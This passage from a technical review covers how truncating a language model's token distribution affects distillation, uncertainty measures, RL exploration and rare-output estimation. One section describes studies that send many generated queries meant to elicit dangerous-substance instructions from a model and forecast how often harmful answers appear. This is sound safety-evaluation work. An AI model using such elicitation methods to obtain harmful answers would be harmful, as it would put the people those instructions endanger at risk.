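The tail mass can grow even though the tail logits get no gradient and the gradients on the top-K logits sum to zero. Suppose the head has two tokens, the student splits the head's probability 90 to 10, the teacher splits it evenly, and the student's tail mass is 5%. If training can adjust each logit separately, it lowers the first token's logit and raises the second's by equal amounts until they match. This divides the first token's exponentiated logit by three and multiplies the second's by three. If they start at 9 and 1, they both end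 at 3, so the head's total falls from 10 to 6. The tail's exponentiated logits stay the same, so its share of the probability rises from 5% to 8%.

If the student instead splits the head evenly and the teacher splits it 90 to 10, the same arithmetic shrinks the tail to 3%. Huang and Wei prove that, in general, a small training step makes the tail grow when the student's more probable head tokens also tend to be the ones it overrates most. They expect this when the student is much weaker than the teacher. The proof treats every logit as independent, which isn't true of a real model, and they offer it as motivation rather than a guarantee.

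On-policy training can then amplify the growth. A student with a heavier tail more often writes tokens from outside the teacher's top K. This produces unusual text, on which the teacher is also uncertain. Huang and Wei trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with the reasoning model OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher and K = 16. The student's tail mass rose to about 0.6 and its entropy to about 6. Across checkpoints, accuracy on MATH problems, with answers sampled at a temperature of 1, fell from above 70% to below 20% as the tail grew.

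Their remedy is a tail bucket, and it leaves out only one part of the full loss:

full loss = bucket loss + m × KL(student's tail ‖ teacher's tail)

Here m is again the student's tail mass, and both tails are renormalised. A KL divergence is never negative, so the bucket loss is a lower bound on the full loss, as the tail-bucket entropy is on the full entropy. The two losses are close when m is small, unless the tails are distributed very differently.

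The table gives average accuracy in percent on six sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is in brackets. The sampled-token method compares the two models' log-probabilities only for the token the student generated.

| Student | Sampled token | Top 16, renormalised | Top 16 with a tail bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.2 (75.0) | 33.4 (23.1) | 38.7 (76.3) |
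| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 (41.9) | 10.6 (10.0) | 18.7 (65.7) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3 (83.9) | 42.2 (82.5) | 44.6 (83.6) |

Renormalising did worst in every comparison, and it ruined two of the student models' performance on the science questions. The bucket method's lead over the sampled-token method on mathematics is only 0.4 to 3 points, much smaller than its lead over renormalising. Most of its gain over renormalised top-K distillation therefore comes from avoiding the harm that renormalising does, and the sampled-token method avoids most of that harm too, using only a single token.

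The evaluation probably understates the damage to the student's distribution, because sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.95 removes part of the excess tail. Even with these settings, the renormalised Qwen2.5 student solved only 68.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 77.9% for the student trained with a bucket.

In a test with a different pair of models, the tail grew at every K from 8 to 64, but less at larger values of K. It also grew faster when responses were longer. It didn't grow when the student was an untuned model of the same size and family as the teacher.

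Dropping the renormalisation without adding a bucket was far worse, and the student solved 3.4% of the MATH problems. The remaining sum is lowest when the student assigns each of the teacher's top-K tokens the teacher's probability divided by e (about 2.72), which leaves at least 63% of the student's probability in the tail.

### The size of the tail and its contents

A tail bucket contains only the tail's total probability mass. Adding information about how that mass is spread across tokens is one way to test whether the spread matters.

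Huang and Wei restored the missing part of the full loss with a correction that applies whenever the student generates a tail token. The correction compares the shares of the tail's probability that the teacher and student give to that token, and on average it equals the missing part. Accuracy on mathematics barely changed, rising from 53.6% to 54.4% for one pair of models and from 44.62% to 44.65% for another. In a separate experiment, a student trained with two named tokens and a bucket for the rest scored 30.4%, compared with 30.9% for 32 named tokens.

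So these students needed almost nothing from the tail except its total mass. But the loss weights the spread of that mass across tokens by the student's tail mass, which the bucket loss kept close to zero, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from the spread. It also doesn't cover open-ended text with heavy tails.

Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don't Ignore the Tail*, trained students on full distributions rather than truncated ones. They split the standard loss into a bucket part and a part for the spread within the tail, and gave the tail part extra weight. With K = 10, average scores on eight benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.4 points for three pairs of models. The table shows Full-ECE, a calibration error for which lower is better.

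| Teacher | Standard loss | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.8B | 1.45 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 1.27 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Calibration improved in every case, but the gain shrank as K grew. With K = 1, the "tail" includes the second most likely token, which no one would call noise. With K = 20, the tail starts at rank 21, and less than half of the improvement remains. So most of the benefit seems to come from ranks that a top-20 list would keep.

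Averages like these can hide a single important token. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model with two teachers, one for calling software tools and one for answering directly. One special token opens a tool call. On prompts that needed a direct answer, the answering teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability but included that token only 0.4% of the time. The teacher gave the token a probability of about 0.00000006, while the student gave it far more. Because both distributions were renormalised over those 32 tokens, the loss almost never corrected the student's excess probability.

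The student called a tool in 14.2% of the cases where it should have answered directly. When Shen and colleagues added the teacher's exact logit for that one token at every position of the answers, the rate fell to 3.7%. Adding an unrelated token with a similar teacher probability changed the rate by less than a percentage point, so the drop wasn't due to the longer list. With the first token added, the student also made fewer of the calls it should have made, 79% compared with 92%.

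A tail bucket might have fixed much of this without identifying the token. Suppose the student gave the tool-call token 4% and the teacher's whole tail held 0.01%. That token would then make up nearly all of the student's tail mass, so the bucket gradient described earlier would push it down almost as hard as the full distribution would. The opposite error is harder to fix. If the student gave too little probability to a token that was much likelier than the rest of the teacher's tail, a bucket couldn't single it out, because it records only the tail's total probability and not how the teacher distributes it among tokens.

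### The dispute over noisy tails

Some results favour truncation. *BiLD* (2024) treats the long tail of the logits as noise and reports that keeping only the top 1,024 improved distillation in three settings. Khanbayov and Kurban found that students of two Qwen3 teachers predicted new text slightly better when trained on the top 1,024 tokens than on the full distribution, but the full distribution was clearly better when the teacher was Gemma 3 4B.

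The Qwen3 teachers typically had about 0.05% of their probability outside the top 1,024 tokens, compared with 1.2% for Gemma. This fits the idea that truncation is harmless when the tail holds little probability, but the comparison included only five teachers, and Khanbayov and Kurban call the pattern a lead.

They also tested more directly whether the tail is noise by measuring how consistently a teacher ranks its tail tokens across independent samples of text. They predicted that a small K would work best where the ranking was least consistent. The rank correlations were low, between 0.18 and 0.46 in three settings. The prediction failed because students kept getting closer to the teacher as K rose to 4,096 in all three settings, although the gains beyond 1,024 were below 1%. Closeness to the teacher is a lenient test, since a student that copies the teacher's errors also scores well. The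 result shows that students can learn something from an inconsistently ranked tail, but not that what they learn is useful.

### From training to measurement

These experiments measure what a student model learns. None tests whether the low-probability tail of the teacher's distribution helps predict the teacher's mistakes, so they provide only indirect evidence about uncertainty scores. A bias that accumulates over thousands of training steps could be harmless in a score used only to rank answers.

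Khanbayov and Kurban split positions by the teacher's entropy in an on-policy experiment with K = 100. Truncating to the top K tokens increased the divergence between student and teacher by 8% at low-entropy positions and by 578% at high-entropy ones. The top K tokens are therefore a poor substitute for the full distribution mainly where the teacher is unsure.

The size of a distilled model's tail also depends on how training handled the probability missing from the teacher's truncated distribution. If training renormalised only the teacher, the student's tail is too small. If it renormalised both models, the distillation loss did not constrain the tail's size. Two students of the same teacher could therefore have very different entropies on the same text, which is another reason not to use one entropy threshold for different models.

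The idea behind random sampling carries over more directly. Huang and Wei note that common software for running models returns the log-probability of the token it has just drawn, even when that token isn't on the top-K list. Their correction for the loss has a simple counterpart for entropy. Start with the tail-bucket entropy, and whenever the drawn token y comes from the tail, add

ln(ε / p(y))

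On average, this addition exactly equals the part of the entropy that depends on how the tail is spread. In the four-token example, the estimate is 1.30 nats at 95% of steps and 12.8 at the other 5%, which averages to the true 1.88. The estimate is far too noisy for judging one token, but averaged over 500 similar steps, its typical error would be about 0.1 nats. The method works only if the program samples from the full distribution at the temperature used for the entropy. A program that truncates while generating never draws a tail token, so it never makes the addition.

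## Real alternatives among low-probability tokens

Some of the tokens that truncation removes are good continuations. Dropping one from an uncertainty measure can make the measure understate the model's uncertainty about an answer.

### One answer in many wordings

A fitting token can have a low probability because many strings with the same meaning share the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option, and has little left for "whirlpool bath". The effect is strongest for rare wordings. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 rated "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada"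 above "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so the division largely cancels the effect of its rarity. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on everyday questions (CommonsenseQA) and from 33.2% to 58.0% on science questions (OpenBookQA). But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy part of ARC, which consists of school science questions. Very small probabilities can therefore be used to identify the right answer, but the correction doesn't suit every task.

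Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition between wordings. They used COPA, in which a model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects, for example whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and the equally plausible "it was 3:30AM" about −20, making the second roughly 55 times less likely. They then reversed the sentences and compared how likely "the bar closed" was after each cause. Both times gave about −12, because the scored string was the same and different wordings of the cause no longer competed for probability.

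They conclude that competition is the main reason choosing answers by raw probability works badly. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly than the example does. Reversing the sentences raised accuracy for four of eight GPT models, left one unchanged and lowered it for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may hide a gain in accuracy.

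*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from strings outside the answer options can't change which option wins if those strings together hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. With options at 0.6 and 0.2, other strings hold at most 0.2, which is less than the gap of 0.4. With options at 0.02 and 0.01, other strings could hold up to 0.97 and the gap is only 0.01, so the ranking could easily be wrong.

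Truncation can make this problem worse. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to a single wording of a wrong answer and 0.01 to each of 60 wordings of the right answer, all beginning with different tokens. The right answer then has a total probability of 0.6. Min-p with b = 0.1 has a threshold of 0.04 and keeps only the wrong answer. Renormalising over the top 20 tokens raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.68. Keeping every token doesn't produce a good uncertainty score either. The full token entropy is 3.1 nats, as if there were more than 20 equally likely answers, while the entropy over the two meanings is 0.67 nats. A good score here requires keeping the tail and grouping its tokens by meaning.

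### One text in many tokenisations

A language model's probability for a string is divided among the different ways of splitting it into tokens. Llama 2's tokeniser splits the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but there are 52 possible splits in all, including "Tok", "en" and "s". In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the tokeniser's own choice the canonical tokenisation and ask how much probability the model assigns to the others.

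Summing the probabilities of all tokenisations of a long text exactly is computationally intractable, so they estimated the sum by sampling. In the cases they evaluated, the estimate was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability alone. Some single words are exceptions. For "tongueless", Gemma 2B gives 47% of the probability to the canonical tokenisation and 52% to "tongue" plus "less". For the odd string "Hypnopaturist", one non-canonical tokenisation has 99.5% of the probability and the canonical one has 0.04%.

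The other tokenisations were useful even where they held almost no probability. Geh and colleagues had three models answer multiple-choice questions, first with canonical probabilities and then with the sampled estimates. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent with each method.

| Model | HellaSwag | SocialIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 → 60.4 | 44.1 → 45.4 | 30.8 → 33.1 |
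| Gemma 2B | 54.7 → 55.8 | 48.7 → 48.9 | 30.2 → 31.0 |
| Mamba 130M | 32.4 → 31.6 | 39.1 → 40.9 | 16.6 → 22.3 |

Eight of nine results improved, but most gains are small, and with 1,000 questions per dataset, one percentage point is about ten questions. The largest gain raised the smallest model's accuracy from well below the 25% expected from guessing to slightly below it. Results also improved only when there were too few samples for the estimate to settle, so the number of samples had to be tuned. An estimate from few samples can give unlikely tokenisations more weight than their probability warrants. Setting that weight directly also raised accuracy in eight of nine cases. This is modest evidence that a set of sequences with negligible probability can carry information about correctness. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites Cao and Rimell's earlier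 finding that summing over tokenisations helps most on text from outside the training domain.

Alternative tokenisations can raise entropy even when the content is not in doubt. If a model puts all its probability on the next word being "Tokens", it may still give some of that probability to "T" or "To" as the first token of the word. Entropy over the vocabulary counts this split as uncertainty.

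### Rare text that models underrate

A good continuation may also have a low probability because the model is wrong about it. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so nobody can check this directly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around the problem by treating one model's output as the truth. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and sampled from it at a temperature of 0.85. The result is an artificial language in which every sentence has a known probability. They trained new models on a million of its sentences and computed the error on 500,000 others:

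error = ln(new model's probability) − ln(true probability)

The new models underestimated the probability of most of these sentences. Underestimation was expected on average, because the average error in log probability on sentences drawn from the language is minus the KL divergence between the language's distribution and the model's, so it can't be positive. The underestimation also grew as the sentences became rarer, which is more informative. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off before the error disappeared.

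To find where the missing probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues garbled each test sentence by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens up to 30 times. The model trained on 30 million sentences overestimated the probability of the heavily edited sentences. Among sequences with the same true probability, it gave too little probability to sentences from the language and too much to garbled ones.

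This supports both sides of the argument about truncation. Truncation is meant to remove the probability misplaced on garbled text, but it might also remove the underrated sentences, which are real text. The two errors also bring real and garbled text closer together in probability, so a threshold separates them less well than it would with a perfect model.

These results concern whole sentences, and a rare sentence may contain no tail tokens. In the artificial language, "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about one in 36 million, which averages roughly 0.1 per token. LeBrun and colleagues' example of rare but well-formed English, "The East pond in Parc Lafontaine was filled to the brim with Diet Coke", probably does contain one, at "Diet". The models they tested were also small and old, and they acknowledge that their artificial languages may be less structured than real ones.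 They expect the task to be easier than modelling real text, because the language came from a model of the same kind as most of those they tested.

### Words that open a new line of reasoning

An unlikely word can change the course of a model's reasoning. A model that writes "wait" or "however" while solving a mathematics problem often then checks a step or tries another method. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, call such words "reasoning sparks" and argue that training tends to eliminate them.

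This training uses problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem. Training then raises the probability of every token in answers that score above the group's average and lowers it for every token in the others, so a "wait" in a failed answer is penalised along with the mistake that made the answer fail. As GRPO training went on, words like "wait" came to appear mostly where the model already gave them a high probability, so they no longer introduced alternatives to what it would have written anyway.

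Adding a bonus for high entropy, the obvious remedy, did more harm than good. Huang and colleagues found that it increased the sampling of irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine". The bonus's effect on the logits helps explain why. It pushes each token's logit in proportion to the token's probability times the difference between its surprisal and the entropy. In the four-token example, this lowers the first two tokens and raises all the others. The 99,996 tail tokens get 89% of the total upward push, and the third and fourth tokens, which are the real alternatives, get 11%. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) proves a more general result about how the bonus's push spreads over the tail as the vocabulary grows, but notes that softmax usually makes the effect on each tail token small.

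The paper's own method, Lp-Reg, is designed to protect useful low-probability tokens without also protecting irrelevant ones. It first applies a min-p filter to the model's distribution, removing every token with less than 2% of the most likely token's probability, and renormalises the rest. It then adds a KL divergence penalty when the model's distribution departs from the filtered one. The penalty becomes large when the model's probability for a surviving token approaches zero. It applies only if the sampled token was among the least likely 0.5% or 1% in the training batch, passed the filter, and came from an answer that scored below average.

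The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of mathematics problems, using each method's best score during training. All four versions trained only on answers from the current model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.6 | 57.4 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 23.3 | 50.4 |
| Updating only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 50.7 | 57.5 |
| Lp-Reg | 52.5 | 60.2 |

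Lp-Reg leads by only one point on the 32-billion-parameter model, where two competing methods reached 51.5% when they made several updates on each batch of answers. Lp-Reg scored 50.6% when it also made several updates per batch. The gain is clearer on the smaller model. Without the filter, accuracy collapsed and entropy rose sharply, which is direct evidence that protecting every unlikely token is harmful.

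Lp-Reg's filter is a probability threshold, so it can discard real alternatives, as any truncation rule can. Huang and colleagues justify it by comparing exploratory words with irrelevant ones, counting only cases where the word was among the 64 most likely tokens and had a probability below 0.1. The exploratory words had a higher average probability throughout training. But two groups with different averages can overlap substantially, and Huang and colleagues accept that no threshold separates these two perfectly. For example, the filter removes a useful "wait" as noise when its probability is 1% of the leading token's.

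Lp-Reg also provides little evidence about the deep tail. If the leading token has a probability of 0.5, about 50 tokens at most can pass its filter, and in the four-token example only the leading four do. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that useful alternatives lie even closer to the top. It reports that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice at only 1–3% of positions, mostly where entropy was high, and never introduced a token from outside the original model's top five. These results show which alternatives this kind of training uses, but the tail may contain others. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can't learn from a behaviour it never samples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found in a controlled setting that, with a more detailed and accurate reward, a model could learn behaviours to which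 it had originally assigned almost no probability.

### Unlikely tokens in correct answers

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) study the opposite mistake in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*. A correct answer may contain a calculation error that the model later fixes or a stretch of irrelevant text, and GRPO rewards those tokens too. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in correct answers that a small Qwen3 model produced during the first 50 training updates. At each point they examined, between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside errors were still being rewarded.

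Their method, TACO, gives less reward to tokens that are surprising for their context. Its risk score can be written as

risk = surprisal − H + ln α

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The score is positive when the token's probability is below α × exp(−H), which is the same kind of relative threshold that η-sampling uses. With α = 0.1, for example, the threshold is 0.015 in the four-token example and 0.09 at a step whose entropy is only 0.1 nats. Lou and colleagues reason that an unlikely token at an uncertain step may be exploration, whereas one at a confident step is more likely to be a mistake.

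TACO reduces the reward gradually as the risk rises and never removes it completely, so a useful rare token can still gain probability if it keeps appearing in correct answers. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 31.8% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 40.6% to 43.8% for one with 4 billion. The best competing method scored 29.6% and 41.7% on these models. One competitor, STAPO, also weakens the updates from tokens with unusually large gradients.

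As with η-sampling, the tail affects this threshold through the entropy. Using the renormalised entropy of the top four tokens would raise the threshold in the example from 0.015 to 0.031, so a token with probability 0.02 would become suspect.

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with Lp-Reg's approach as well. It finds that penalties on unlikely tokens help keep entropy down, and that restricting those penalties raises entropy and can make training collapse. It also finds that rewarding one unlikely token can raise the probability of others. If training rewards the fourth token in the example and can adjust each logit separately, the first token's logit falls by 0.50 per unit of step size, while a tail token's barely changes. After softmax, the tail's share of the probability therefore grows by roughly 25%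 per unit, and the first token's shrinks at about the same rate. Penalising the fourth token shrinks the tail's share and raises the first token's.

Penalising likely tokens also does little to raise the probability of unlikely ones. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) considers a case where several equally likely tokens hold nearly all the probability. When training penalises one of them, the others gain almost all the probability it loses. An alternative that starts with low probability will usually stay there until the model happens to sample it in a successful answer.

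### Rare outputs over many queries

An output that is too rare to appear in a test will still appear if people use the model enough. An output with a probability of 0.00001 per query should appear about ten times in a million queries, and the chance that it never appears in them is about 1 in 22,000. When an output is harmful, it therefore matters a lot how small its probability is.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They generated up to 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that a Claude model would give one specific harmful answer. This takes a single pass through the model, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each query i has probability p(i), the chance of at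 least one harmful answer is

1 − Π (1 − p(i))

If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.00003 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, which a small test may not include. One forecasting method therefore transforms each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The line relates the score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it, so extending it predicts the highest score among many more queries. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, but 72% of the predictions were within a factor of ten. A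 simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. The forecasts assume that future queries resemble those in the test, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model.

Wu and Hilton (2024) address a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimate how often a given token is the model's most likely next token over random inputs. For their target tokens, this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Running the model on n random inputs is useless for estimating a probability far below 1/n, because the count will almost always be zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

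"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares several methods on transformers of one, two and four layers, allowing 65,536 runs of the model for each estimate. The true probabilities came from about 4.3 billion runs. The most accurate methods search for inputs that give the target token the highest logit, then correct for how unusual those inputs are. Another method works even if the target never has the highest logit in any run. It splits each of the n final hidden states it has collected into two uncorrelated parts, recombines parts from different inputs to make n² artificial hidden states, and counts how many of these would give the target the highest logit. This was less accurate than searching but more accurate than the simplest method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the top logit and the target's. The bell curve method was barely more accurate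 than guessing the same value for every token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search methods often return zero for the rarest tokens because they find no input that produces them. Recombining hidden states avoids this but tends to overestimate, since uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their alternative breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones, such as splitting a one-in-a-million event into six successive steps that each succeed one time in ten. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, this method beat recombination on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were much worse, recombination was often the better choice.

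Both lines of work use information that truncation discards. A top-20 list can't give the probability of a specific answer if any of the answer's tokens is missing from the list, and a token that is never chosen still has a logit that shows how far it was from being chosen. The truncated distribution is the right one to use in one case, when a developer always samples with top-p. If the first token of a harmful answer then falls outside the kept set, users can't get that answer through that service. An estimate based on the truncated distribution no longer applies if someone runs the same model with a different sampler.

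### What repeated sampling misses

Many uncertainty measures sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. "USA" and "United States" count as one answer, so differences in wording don't raise the entropy. But the method can count only answers that were sampled. The table shows the chance that at least one sample contains an alternative of a given probability.

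| Probability of the alternative | Seen in 10 samples | Seen in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Suppose a model gives one answer 97% of the time and another 3%. The true entropy over meanings is 0.13 nats. With ten samples, the estimate is zero 74% of the time and at least 0.33 the rest of the time, for an average of about 0.09. More samples bring the average closer to the true value. But if the sampler has cut the 3% answer, the estimate is zero no matter how many samples one draws.

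Common sampling settings can remove an answer with 3% probability. If it and the more likely answer begin with different tokens, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 both remove it, while top-K with K = 50 keeps it. If the 3% is split over ten wordings that begin with different tokens, each has 0.3%, and even min-p at 0.01 removes all ten. Low temperature has a similar effect, although it removes no tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, an alternative that begins with a single 3% token falls to 0.1%, and a set of ten samples will include it about 1% of the time.

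Sampling from the full distribution, however, sometimes picks a tail token that derails the answer and gives it a new meaning. This raises the entropy for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. If tail tokens have a total probability of 0.5% at each step, 39% of 100-token answers will contain at least one, compared with only 2.5% of five-token answers. The case for sampling without truncation is therefore much stronger for short factual answers than for long ones. To test whether truncation helps, one can sample answers to the same questions with and without it and compare how well the two entropies predict errors.

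Someone who can read the token probabilities doesn't have to rely on random sampling to find the alternatives. A program can force each of the most likely first tokens in turn, let the model complete the answer, and weight each result by the first token's probability. A token with a probability of 3% is always among the 33 most likely, so trying that many will always include it. To cover alternatives spread over many rarer tokens, the program can also sample a few of the remaining first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then divide the total probability of those remaining tokens among the answers the sampled ones lead to.
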